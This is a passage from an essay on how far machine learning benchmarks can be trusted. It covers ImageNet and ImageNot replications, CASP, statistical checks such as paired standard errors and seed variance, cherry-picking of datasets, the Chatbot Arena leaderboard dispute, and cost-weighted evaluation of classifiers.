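Nobody has fully explained why the worst case did not happen. Mania and colleagues found that ImageNet models agree with each other far more than their accuracies alone would imply, and tend to misclassify the same images. If a test set overstates one model's accuracy, it will therefore overstate the others' too, so testing a thousand similar models is much less likely to produce a misleading score than testing a thousand independent ones. They calculated that this similarity allows about four times as many models to be tested with the same confidence.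 That is useful but doesn't fully explain the difference between the worst case and what Recht and colleagues saw, although the improvement is much larger under a further assumption about the models' predictions.

Other researchers have proposed that people mostly just check whether a new model beat the previous best, which reveals little about the test set. ImageNet's 1,000 possible answers per picture may also help, because they make lucky guesses harder to exploit. Mania and colleagues expect the full explanation to combine several of these factors. They also mention that the makers of a new test set for MNIST, an old benchmark of handwritten digits, found no overfitting. These are reasons to trust the method, but they all come from picture benchmarks that have held up well.

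### A deliberately different ImageNet

The replication showed that model rankings hold on pictures collected the same way, but it could not establish whether ImageNet had led researchers to design networks suited only to that dataset. ImageNet has many peculiarities, including 147 categories of dog, and researchers might have built different networks if they had used another benchmark.

For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a data set that is similar to ImageNet in size but otherwise as different as possible. It has 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each, and none of the classes, which include "cleats" and "batter", appear in ImageNet. A program picked the pictures from a huge web crawl by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions of the classes. No person checked the labels, and many of them are wrong. The two data sets look different enough that a network could learn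 to tell which one a picture came from with 97 per cent accuracy.

Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine milestone network designs, from AlexNet in 2012 to much later ones, from scratch on ImageNot. Recht and colleagues had instead tested models already trained on ImageNet.

The experiment was open to bias because Salaudeen and Hardt knew which ranking would make a good story and could have adjusted settings until they got it. To limit this risk, they gave every design the same number of training runs, searched the same few settings for each, and allowed themselves to widen the search only if a model failed to train at all.

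The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies were much lower, about 40 to 60 per cent instead of 57 to 85, as one would expect with so many wrong labels. But the best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both data sets. When Salaudeen and Hardt plotted each design's improvement over AlexNet on one data set against its improvement on the other, the points lay almost on a straight line, with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

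This is strong evidence for external validity, which is how well a finding on one data set holds on others. It suggests that the field would have recognised the same advances if it had spent the 2010s competing on ImageNot, and that a benchmark doesn't need clean labels to rank models correctly. Hardt's group has since supported the second point with theory, showing that a benchmark builder with unreliable labellers and a fixed budget ranks models best by getting one label each for many pictures instead of several labels each for fewer.

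However, Salaudeen and Hardt chose the nine designs for their influence, and a design becomes influential partly by doing well on ImageNet. The experiment therefore can't show whether researchers discarded ideas that failed on ImageNet but would have done well elsewhere. Large gaps also separate many of the nine, and Salaudeen and Hardt acknowledge that chance could affect the order of designs that were nearly equal. ImageNot, like ImageNet, is a collection of web pictures, each to be labeled with one noun. An earlier study that they discuss found that rankings on some smaller and older picture collections did not match ImageNet's cleanly, although the overall correlation was strong.

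Hardt concludes from this that the main scientific product of benchmarks is rankings, not accuracies. On Qiu's ladder of claims, then, a good benchmark can support the comparative claim that one design is better than another, even on new data. The numerical claim applies only to the test set that produced it. A large gap on a leaderboard is reasonable evidence that method B is better than method A at recognising objects in photographs, but a score of 88 per cent doesn't show that B will recognise 88 per cent of objects in other photographs.

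### A contest that tracked a scientific goal

Sorting photographs of terriers was never important in itself. For protein structure prediction, scientists wanted almost exactly what the contest measured.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and much of what it does depends on that shape. Determining the shape by experiment can take years. Since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) have tried to predict protein shapes from the amino acid sequence alone. The organisers use proteins whose shapes experimenters have determined but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many amino acids the prediction puts close to their measured positions.

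For years the results were mediocre. In 2016, the best team's typical score on the hardest proteins was around 40. DeepMind's program AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and an almost completely new version reached 87 in 2020. Its median score across all the proteins that year was 92.4, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable to experimental results. Andrei Lupas, a biologist who helped assess the entries, had spent about ten years trying to determine one protein's structure from X-ray data. Using AlphaFold's prediction, his group had the structure in half an hour. In 2024, two of AlphaFold's developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

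Donoho counts the contest among the longest-running examples of the challenge format. It avoided several of the problems above. Every round used new proteins, so nobody could adapt to the test set. The right answers came from laboratory measurements instead of workers' opinions about photographs. A higher score meant a more accurate structure, which biologists had been asking for.

Even so, the score measured only part of the science. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how the chain folds into it, so much remained to be done on Dellsén's view of progress as understanding. Many proteins also change shape as they work, and a score based on closeness to one measured structure captures little of that. But it would be odd to deny that the 2020 CASP result was scientific progress, and the score made that progress clear within days.

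### Unequal preparation for the test

The strongest results in favour of benchmarks come from a period when every competitor trained on the same data. Language models instead learn from enormous collections of text, mostly from the web, and their makers often don't disclose the contents. If one model was trained on thousands of pages of school mathematics problems and another on few, a mathematics benchmark partly measures that difference in training data. Hardt compares the two models to two students, one of whom is weaker but crammed for the exam.

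Developers can tailor training data to a benchmark without copying the test questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method for choosing training text that suits a set of benchmarks. It scores a sample of ten million web documents by their similarity to more than 14,000 benchmark examples. A second program is trained to predict those scores and is then used to score the whole collection, and the developers train their model on the highest-scoring documents. Even these documents were only moderately similar to any benchmark example, so a search for leaked test questions would probably find none. The method isn't necessarily a problem, because a model trained on more relevant text may be better at the task. But its higher score is then evidence for the choice of text, and a reader might easily credit it to the design of the network.

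Hardt's remedy is to fine-tune every model, or train it a little further, on the same examples of the task before the test. This should remove most of the advantage a model had from earlier training on the task.

Equal preparation does seem to make model rankings more consistent. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared models on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems. Without extra preparation, the models ranked differently on the two, which is strange if both sets measure mathematical ability. After equal preparation, the two rankings agreed much more closely. The paper's version of this preparation needs no separate training data. Each model trains on a single example from the benchmark, then on the remaining questions by trial and error, before it is tested.

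Agreement between two rankings makes both more believable, but it doesn't make them right for every purpose. Giving models the same extra training before testing them is useful to a researcher comparing designs, because it shows which model gains most from that training. A company that plans to use a model without further training has no reason to care about that ranking. The method also requires permission to train the model, which makers of closed models may not give. Recht is pessimistic even about open models, since researchers who fine-tune a model without knowing its original training text can learn only a limited amount from the result.

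### Many tasks, one ranking

ImageNet had one task, but people use language models for translation, programming, medical questions and much else, so benchmark developers combine many tests into one ranking. Choosing how to combine them is the same problem as choosing a voting system, with the tests as voters and the models as candidates.

Suppose a benchmark has five tests and ranks models by their average position. Model A beats model B on three tests and loses on two, so A leads with an average position of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Now someone adds a mediocre model, C. It comes last on the three tests that A wins, but second on the two that B wins, which pushes A down to third on those two. A's average position rises to 1.8, while B's stays at 1.6 because B still comes second three times and first twice. B now leads, even though neither A nor B has changed.

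Comparing the models two at a time would prevent this, since A still beats B on three of the five tests. But when the tests disagree more, pairwise comparison can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can always give a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant candidates and avoid letting a single voter decide everything.

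Averaging scores instead of rankings avoids Arrow's theorem, but it treats a point on a translation test as worth the same as a point on a medical one and lets the tests with the widest spread of scores dominate the average.

In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, Hardt reports that, in practice, adding weak models to popular benchmarks can change the order at the top. Rankings become more sensitive to such irrelevant changes as the tasks become more varied, so developers who want a broader benchmark have to accept a less stable one. The problem shrinks when the tests largely agree, because any sensible rule for combining them then gives about the same order. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) is one attempt to get around the impossibility result for benchmarks with several criteria. A reader who wants a model for programming will usually learn more from the programming test than from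 the overall rank.

### Benchmarks that wear out

A benchmark can rank models only while they still make enough mistakes to tell them apart. The best methods now get about 99.87 per cent on MNIST, which is 13 errors in 10,000 digits. A new method can correct at most 13 more digits, and some of those may be illegible or wrongly labelled.

ImageNet remained useful for much longer, but *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found signs that it was becoming less so after about a decade. The paper compared models' scores on the original labels with their scores on a new, more careful set. The two scores were closely correlated among the weaker half of the models, but less so among the stronger half. Several models agreed with the new labels better than the original labels did, so scoring against the original labels could count a model's correct answers as errors.

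For language models this now takes a year or two. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI designed Humanity's Last Exam to be very hard, with expert-level questions from many disciplines. Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) and reported a best score of 8 per cent on the full set of questions. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 per cent with access to tools.

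A rise like that is very good evidence that models have improved, and minor objections about the training data are unlikely to explain it away. It also means the exam will soon be of little use for telling which of the leading models is best.

Writing harder questions is the natural response, but it has limits. Some researchers have proposed dynamic benchmarks, in which people keep adding examples that the current best model gets wrong. Hardt's group proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds. Other researchers let one language model mark another's answers, which is cheap, but the markers favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct for this bias using some human-marked answers. According to Hardt, when the model under test is at least as good as its marker, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers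 would. In that case, people who know the right answers still have to mark at least half as many as they would without the model marker, and such people are becoming difficult to find for the hardest questions.

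## Checking whether a reported improvement is real

If one method labels 176 of 200 test pictures correctly and another labels 170, the difference may be due to luck. The test pictures may happen to suit the first method, its training may have gone unusually well, or its developers may have tried many versions and reported the best one. If the benchmark combines several tasks, a single task may account for the whole lead. The effect of the test pictures is the easiest to check, because the developers already have the answers.

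### Comparing the answers one by one

The totals of 176 and 170 don't show how often the two methods disagreed. Suppose the new method got all of the old method's 170 pictures right and six more. It was right in all six disagreements, and six tosses of a fair coin all land the same way only about 3 per cent of the time. Now suppose it gained 16 pictures and lost 10. The totals are the same, but 26 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 about a third of the time. In the second case, the six extra pictures are weak evidence that the new method is better.

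Statisticians call this a paired comparison. If only the new model is right on b items and only the old one on c items, out of n in total, then

gain = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Suppose an old and a new model give different results on 300 of 10,000 items, and the new one is right on 170 of them and the old one on the other 130. The gain is 40 items, or 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.17 points. Two equally accurate models would differ by at least this much only about 2 per cent of the time.

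A reader who knew only the two accuracies, say 90.0 and 90.4 per cent, would have to treat them as results from separate tests. The standard error of the difference would then be 0.42 points, so the 0.4-point gain would look like noise. Pairing helps because both models are tested on the same easy and hard items, so much of the luck in choosing items cancels out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends publishing the paired differences and their standard errors, as well as each model's score, when comparing language models.

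Language models usually generate text partly at random, which adds more noise. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, warns that scores from two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that averaging reduces the paired standard error from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

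The simple formula also assumes that items are independent. If ten questions are about the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. According to *evalci*, standard errors that account for repeated use of the same item can be more than three times the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. If the true standard error were twice the 0.17 points above, the gain of 0.4 points would be little more than one standard error.

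### Training the method again

A paired test compares two trained models, but a paper usually claims that one method is better than another. Training a model again with the same method would produce a slightly different model, because training starts from random values and takes the examples in a random order. The model also depends on how the researchers split the data and searched for good settings.

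In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much each of these choices matters on five tasks, including CIFAR-10, two language tasks and a prediction problem in immunology. For each source of chance, such as the starting values, they trained 200 models, varying only that source. They also repeated the whole search for settings 20 times with each of three common search methods.

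Using different samples of the data caused the most variance in scores. Different starting values generally caused less than half as much, about the same as repeated searches for settings. All these sources together changed scores by roughly as much as a typical published improvement on the same tasks.

Many careful authors train a method with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting values, and report the average. This helps less than it seems to, because all the runs share one data split and one set of tuned settings. Any luck in those is present in every run. If V is the variance of a single run, k the number of runs and ρ the correlation between them, the variance of the average is

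V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

With a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 runs has a variance of about 0.505V, slightly more than the 0.5V for the average of two independent runs. Bouthillier and colleagues found much the same in practice. Even on the task where changing only the starting values worked best, the average was only about as precise as that of two independent runs, no matter how many runs it included.

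Also changing the data split and the other random choices makes the runs less alike without requiring more computation. In one set of experiments, 100 such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when the search for settings was repeated for each run. The 100 faster runs gave as much information as between 2 and 100 independent ones, depending on the task.

They also proposed a rule for deciding whether a new method is better. The authors train both methods on the same series of random data splits and count how often the new one wins. It should win at least 75 per cent of the time, and the margin of error should rule out 50 per cent. Simulations based on the five tasks gave these approximate error rates:

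| Rule for declaring the new method better | Accepts a false improvement | Misses a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score in one run of each | 10% | 75% |
| Average of 50 runs is higher by a typical published margin | under 5% | 90% |
| Wins at least 75% of paired runs, beyond the margin of error | 5% | 30% |

The second rule misses so much because its threshold is too high. A typical published margin was about two standard deviations of a single run, but a method can win three runs in four with a lead of about one standard deviation. The 75 per cent threshold is itself a convention, chosen because it separated noise from published improvements on these five tasks.

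Applying the rule also requires permission and money to retrain the models. Bouthillier and colleagues say that it doesn't apply to a finished model available only through a company's service. A buyer choosing between two such models needs only the paired test. But if a company has trained one large model with a new method and one without it, a clear win for the first shows that it is the better model, and is much weaker evidence that the method is better.

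### Reporting the best of many results

Suppose a team trains ten equally good variants of a method, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 0.3 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.46 points, above the variants' true level. With 50 variants, it will be about 2.2 standard deviations above. If the team compares its best variant with one run of the baseline, it will probably report an improvement where none exists. The advantage disappears when someone tests the chosen variant on new data.

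Unequal tuning, which produced the supposed improvements over the LSTM, has a similar effect. Researchers often tune their own method extensively, then run the baseline with its default settings or copy its score from an older paper. Part of the resulting gain is luck, and the baseline might have matched the rest with equal tuning.

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 papers re-examining machine learning evaluations, and found this problem in many fields. In product recommendation, an old technique called matrix factorisation beat all the newer methods when it was well tuned. In document search, a method from 2004 outperformed every neural network developed up to 2019. In metric learning, which trains programs to judge how alike two things are, most of the apparent progress came from better underlying networks and more tuning. Most of these papers were written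 to find faults, so they can't show what share of published gains is false, but they do show that the problem is not confined to language models.

Even the scoring program can affect a reported improvement. Machine translation researchers commonly use BLEU, which scores a translation by comparing it with a human one. Liao and colleagues report that changing BLEU's settings, which papers often don't state, could move a score by as much as 1.8 points, while the two leading systems on one dataset were 0.14 points apart.

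Authors also choose which datasets to report. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, tested 13 methods for predicting quantities such as sales or traffic, using a varied collection of datasets. For each method, they looked for the small group of datasets on which it ranked highest. With four datasets, a common number in such papers, they could present six of the 13 methods as the best and ten as among the top three. With three datasets, the figures rose to seven and twelve. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40 per cent, but they could still present ten methods as among the top three.

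This shows only what authors could do. A biased choice of datasets can be accidental, since authors may copy the datasets in an earlier paper, and readers often can't tell whether it was deliberate. To show how such a choice can mislead, *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) introduced a deliberately silly method that compares two series of measurements after throwing away the first quarter of each. The method beat the baseline on all 20 datasets that the paper chose to show, but its advantage vanished on the full collection.

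Contest organisers can limit these problems by keeping a second test set secret. On the competition website Kaggle, entrants see their scores on a public test set while they work, and a private one decides the final ranking. In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) used the two sets to measure noise in eight medical contests. They compared the shift in entries' scores between the two sets with the winner's lead over an entry at the edge of the top 10 per cent.

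In five of the eight contests, the noise was larger than the winner's lead. In a sixth, which involved outlining collapsed lungs, scores fell by more than the winner's lead from the public test set to the private one, a sign that entrants had fitted their programs to the public set. In the other two, the winner's lead exceeded the noise. This comparison overstates the noise a little, because a shift between two test sets includes the luck in both, and only the private set decided the prize. Still, many of the entries near the top were probably about equally good.

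### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-known argument about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a request, reads responses from two unnamed models and picks the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry statistical model, in which the gap between two scores determines how often one language model should beat the other. On the site's scale, a lead of 17 points means winning about 52 per cent of the votes, and a lead of 100 points about 64 per cent.

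Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that companies were testing several unreleased variants on the site and publishing only the score of the one they released. They counted the private variants tested between January and March 2025 and found 27 from Meta, ten from Google and none from university laboratories. Meta released its Llama 4 models shortly afterwards. The paper discloses that several members of the team worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

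One paper argues that choosing the best of many scores inflates the published score. This is true in principle, but the paper's estimates of the size of the effect are inconsistent. One part gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a simulation, and another gives about 50 points from 20.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a live test on Chatbot Arena with two identical copies of a small Cohere model, submitted under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

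Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It added that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores could be ordinary noise. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the simulation had drawn scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had simply picked, and that this width determined the result. When Arena ran its own simulation with real votes, the best of 50 variants gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain shrank as new votes came in.

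Arena has the better case on how much luck can raise a score. The margins of error on the two identical copies were about 20 points either way. If these were the usual 95 per cent margins, the standard error was about 10 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high, far less than 100. But luck of this size can still change a model's rank, since four models ranked between the two identical copies, which were 17 points apart.

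Arena also argued that if the variants really differ, helping a company find its best one is part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable as long as the company releases that variant and its customers share the voters' preferences. With Llama 4, Meta did not release the variant it had listed on Arena. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added a separate entry for the version that the public could download.

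Private testing also gives companies more of the site's data, because every variant receives requests from visitors. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. As the share from the site rose from none to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests whose answers are marked by a language model rather than by people. The experiment shows that training on the site's data helps a model answer similar requests, but it doesn't show how much that training would raise a score from human voters.

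Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every variant's score and to limit private tests, for example to three at a time. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several variants privately. If a company releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. The new votes remove most of the luck from the score, but readers still don't learn how many variants the company tried.

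### When one task decides the average

Many benchmarks rank models by their average score across several tasks. Suppose two new methods, B and C, both beat an older one by an average of 0.8 points over five tasks. B gains 6 points on one task and loses half a point on each of the others, while C gains a little on all five.

*State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) proposes three measures to distinguish such cases. The effect size is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps. The win rate is the share of tasks on which the leading model does better. The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would erase the lead.

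| | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps on the five tasks | +6, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | +0.8, +0.9, +0.7, +0.8, +0.8 |
| Average gap | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Effect size | 0.28 | 11.3 |
| Win rate | 20% | 100% |
| Breakdown point | 20% (one task) | No removal reverses the order |

B is better than the old method at one task and slightly worse at the rest. It may be valuable for that one task, but "state of the art on five tasks" would be a poor description of it.

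Oh applied the measures to ten public leaderboards, covering language, images, video, speech, tables of data and forecasting. On each, Oh took the top 20 models, or all 14 where there were fewer, and compared every pair, 1,702 pairs altogether. Oh called a pair fragile if the leader had an effect size of 0.2 or less, a win rate of 60 per cent or less, or a breakdown point of 20 per cent or less. Just over half of all pairs were fragile. The rates for five of the leaderboards show the range:

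| Leaderboard | Fails effect size | Fails win rate | Fails breakdown point | Fails at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% |
| VBench (video generation) | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% |
| TabArena (predicting numbers from tables) | 3% | 47% | 55% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting, absolute error) | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting, squared error) | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

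Counting a pair as fragile if it fails any one of three tests raises the rate, but not by much, because mostly the same pairs fail each test. On all ten leaderboards, the combined rate is at most 11 points above the highest rate for a single test.

On HELM MMLU, a leading model fails the breakdown test if removing its 11 best subjects out of 57 would erase its lead. If the gaps followed a bell curve, passing would take an effect size of about 0.35, well above the 0.2 that Oh's first test requires. A lead can therefore be real and still fail. A standard significance test showed a clear difference in 75 per cent of the HELM MMLU pairs, so at least 14 per cent of all the pairs differed clearly but failed the breakdown test.

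The measures can be too lenient when there are few tasks, so passing all three tests doesn't prove that a lead is real. The speech leaderboard has only eight datasets. More than half of its model pairs passed, but the significance test could separate the models in only 9 per cent of them.

A low win rate is also hard to interpret when a benchmark deliberately combines different tasks. If half the tasks test mathematics and half test translation, a model may have a low win rate because it is good mainly at mathematics, not because its lead is accidental. Oh acknowledges that the measures can't distinguish these cases. The fragility rate also depends on how errors are averaged. Changing from absolute to squared error raised it from 62 to 75 per cent on the same forecasts, because squaring lets a few large errors dominate. For TabArena, Oh averaged errors in each dataset's own units, so datasets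 with numerically larger errors count for more. The official leaderboard uses a chess-style rating system instead, so the 58 per cent describes a different ranking from the one its users see.

In the paper's results, fragility is below 50 per cent on four of the ten leaderboards with the normal thresholds, although Oh says at one point that it stays above 50 per cent on all ten even with lenient ones. The more useful finding is that on HELM MMLU, 53 per cent of pairs among the top ten models were fragile, compared with 20 per cent among the top 60. Claims to be the state of the art are about the very top of a ranking, where the order is least certain. Using more tasks didn't lower the rate, which was 30 per cent with a sample of seven subjects and 39 per cent with all 57.

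*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) had earlier reached a similar conclusion by changing the mixture of tasks. It took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, and ranked the models on every possible set of four tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three. About 50 of the models never won. The benchmark was good at identifying a small group of strong models, but which of them came first depended on the tasks included.

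### What a reviewer can ask for

Most of these checks need no new experiments. Authors who kept their models' answers can count the disagreements and report a paired standard error within minutes. If they trained a method several times, they can also report the score of every run and what varied between runs. Anyone can work out the win rate, the effect size and the breakdown point from a table of per-task results.

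To check for selection, reviewers have to ask researchers directly how many variants and settings they tried for their own method, how many they tried for the baseline, and why they chose their datasets. Reviewers usually can't verify the answers. But if a paper reports a gain of 0.4 points and the researchers won't say whether they tried two variants or 200, the gain is weak evidence.

Few authors provide even the simplest of these checks unless asked. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a survey which found that only 6 per cent of contests on outlining organs and other structures in medical images used a statistical test. Meanwhile, Oh found the phrase "state of the art" in the abstracts of 20 to 41 per cent of the papers accepted at six large AI conferences in 2025, depending on the conference. Some of those abstracts may use the phrase only to describe other people's methods.

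Reviewers can also ask for more accurate wording and layout. If a method has the best average but loses on many tasks, Oh suggests saying that it "ranks first on this benchmark". Bouthillier and colleagues recommend that results tables highlight every method within the margin of error of the best, not only the winner. Oh also advises reviewers to think carefully before telling authors to compare their method with the latest state of the art, since such requests push authors to pursue small improvements that may not be real.

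## Checking whether an improvement matters outside the benchmark

Even if checks for luck, selection and unequal tuning all confirm that a new method beats the old one by 0.4 percentage points, the gain may make no difference to anyone. Wagstaff reviewed 152 papers from the 2011 ICML conference to see how often researchers looked into this. Of the 148 papers that contained experiments, 34 used only synthetic (artificially generated) data, standard data sets from the UCI archive at the University of California, Irvine, or both. Only one paper interpreted its results in the context of the field that the data came from.

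The archive's data sets include measurements of iris flowers and descriptions of mushrooms. Wagstaff wrote that many researchers had competed to classify both, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. Perhaps scientists in those fields didn't need a classifier. Wagstaff doesn't explain what counted as interpreting a result, but a looser definition would change the conclusion only if dozens more papers met it.

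More recently, researchers have counted how often anyone used the system. In *Incentives Of EdTech*, Gaudeau, O'Driscoll and colleagues (2026) reviewed 204 papers from 2024 and 2025 on language technology for education, such as programs that mark essays. In 162 of them, or 79 per cent, the system never reached real users. About 10 per cent reported genuine deployment. Of the 97 papers that mentioned teachers, only 26 involved any in the research. Gaudeau and colleagues are concerned that the papers rarely discuss how a system could get from the benchmark to a classroom. They don't consider the lack of deployment itself a failing, since basic research may have to come first.

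In *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) found a similar gap in 112 papers about AI agents for social good, which are programs that plan and act towards goals such as disaster relief. Only 28 papers reported any real-world use or even a small test. The count probably missed some trials, because it relied on titles and abstracts, and language models alone labelled more than half of the papers. But one would expect fields whose stated purpose is to help people to test their systems on people more often than the rest of machine learning does.

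### Equal percentages, unequal worth

Wagstaff argues that accuracy gains on different data sets only look comparable because accuracy always runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A botanist might be satisfied with 80 per cent accuracy on irises, but someone who plans to eat a mushroom needs at least 99 per cent. By those standards, a rise from 90 to 95 per cent would be worthless to both, because the iris classifier was already good enough and the mushroom classifier would still be too dangerous to use.

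A significance test can show that luck is an unlikely explanation for a gain of 0.4 points, but it doesn't measure how much that gain would help a botanist or a patient.

Ranking methods by accuracy can even put them in the wrong order. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. It could use Model X, use Model Y, or tell everyone they are healthy. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary follow-up test, whereas a missed case may lead to a death, so suppose that one missed case does as much harm as 50 false alarms. The total harm in the table is then 50 times the number of missed cases, plus the number of false alarms.

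| Method | Ill people found | Ill people missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call everyone healthy | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 5,000 |
| Model X | 60 | 40 | 100 | 98.6% | 2,100 |
| Model Y | 90 | 10 | 300 | 96.9% | 800 |

Accuracy ranks the three exactly backwards. The most accurate method never finds a single ill person.

The figure of 50 is an assumption, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If one missed case does as much harm as r false alarms, the total harm, measured in false alarms, is 100r for calling everyone healthy, 40r + 100 for Model X and 10r + 300 for Model Y. Accuracy ranks the three in exactly the wrong order whenever r is above about 6.7. Calling everyone healthy is the best choice only if r is below about 1.7, which would mean that a missed case is hardly worse than an unnecessary test.

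Using accuracy amounts to setting r to 1. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains that accuracy measures the harm done by wrong decisions only if both kinds of error are equally harmful. In criminal sentencing, this would mean treating a wrongful imprisonment as no worse than a wrongful release. Yet accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at ICML in 2024, according to the paper's survey, which used a language model to read 2,610 papers from three conferences.

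Accuracy also depends on how common the disease is in the test set. Suppose a hospital uses the same models on 10,000 patients, 2,000 of whom are ill, and each model still catches the same share of ill people and wrongly flags the same share of healthy ones. Model Y's accuracy is now 95.6 per cent, Model X's is 91.2 per cent, and calling everyone healthy scores 80 per cent, which reverses the earlier order.

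Researchers often avoid choosing a balance between the two kinds of error by reporting the area under the ROC curve, which summarises how well a classifier does across all alarm thresholds. Wagstaff objects that the summary includes thresholds nobody would use, such as those that produce huge numbers of false alarms.

Someone therefore has to decide how bad each error is, and people may disagree. Flores and colleagues point out that in prostate cancer screening, a missed case can mean death, while a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Patients weigh these harms differently. Flores and colleagues suggest averaging the harm from errors over the range of values that experts find plausible, so that people don't have to agree on one. If doctors' estimates of r in the screening example ran from 10 to 100, Model Y would be better at every value, so the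 disagreement wouldn't affect the choice of model.

### From a score to a claim about the world

Psychologists have long dealt with a similar problem. An intelligence test yields a number of right answers, but people want to draw conclusions about intelligence. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the thing it is supposed to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the idea to machine learning, and treat validity as a property of the conclusion rather than of the test. They write a sound inference as

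M(F) ∧ A → I

The measured performance M(F) of a set of models F, together with a set of assumptions A, implies the conclusion I. The same score can therefore support a modest conclusion but not a more ambitious one that needs stronger assumptions. Anyone using a benchmark should state the conclusion precisely, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence for and against them, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka do this for three benchmarks.

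Engineers used ImageNet to conclude that computers were getting better at classifying images in general. That conclusion requires the scores to hold on new pictures from the same source and on other collections, and ImageNet's task to be a fair version of image classification. The last assumption is doubtful, because about a fifth of the pictures have several plausible labels and ImageNet accepts only one. To compensate, the contest allowed five guesses per picture. A program shown a miniature schnauzer could then guess "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" and be marked correct. If the dog was sitting in a street, a program that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would be marked wrong, although its guesses were much more sensible. Freiesleben and Zezulka, like Hardt, therefore trust ImageNet's rankings but not its error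 rates. The rankings are enough to support the claim that the field made progress on the task.

WeatherBench compares weather forecasting programs on records of past weather. A neural network called GraphCast was the first machine learning model to beat a leading physics-based forecasting system on several of WeatherBench's main measures. A power company would be justified in concluding from this that it should switch to GraphCast only if the errors that cost the company most also lower the score most, and the test conditions match the company's own. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this requirement consequential validity.

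WeatherBench's designers chose its tasks and measures carefully on the basis of meteorological theory, but its default scores don't meet this requirement, partly because blurry forecasts can score better than sharp ones. Suppose a storm is about to drop 40 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, each equally likely to be hit. A forecaster who picks one town is exactly right half the time. The other half, the forecasts for both towns are off by 40 millimetres, for a total squared error of 3,200, so the average is 1,600. A forecaster who predicts 20 millimetres for both towns always has a total squared error of 800. The second forecaster's average error is half as large, even though the two moderate showers in the forecast certainly won't happen. GraphCast's longer-range forecasts are often too smooth in this way.

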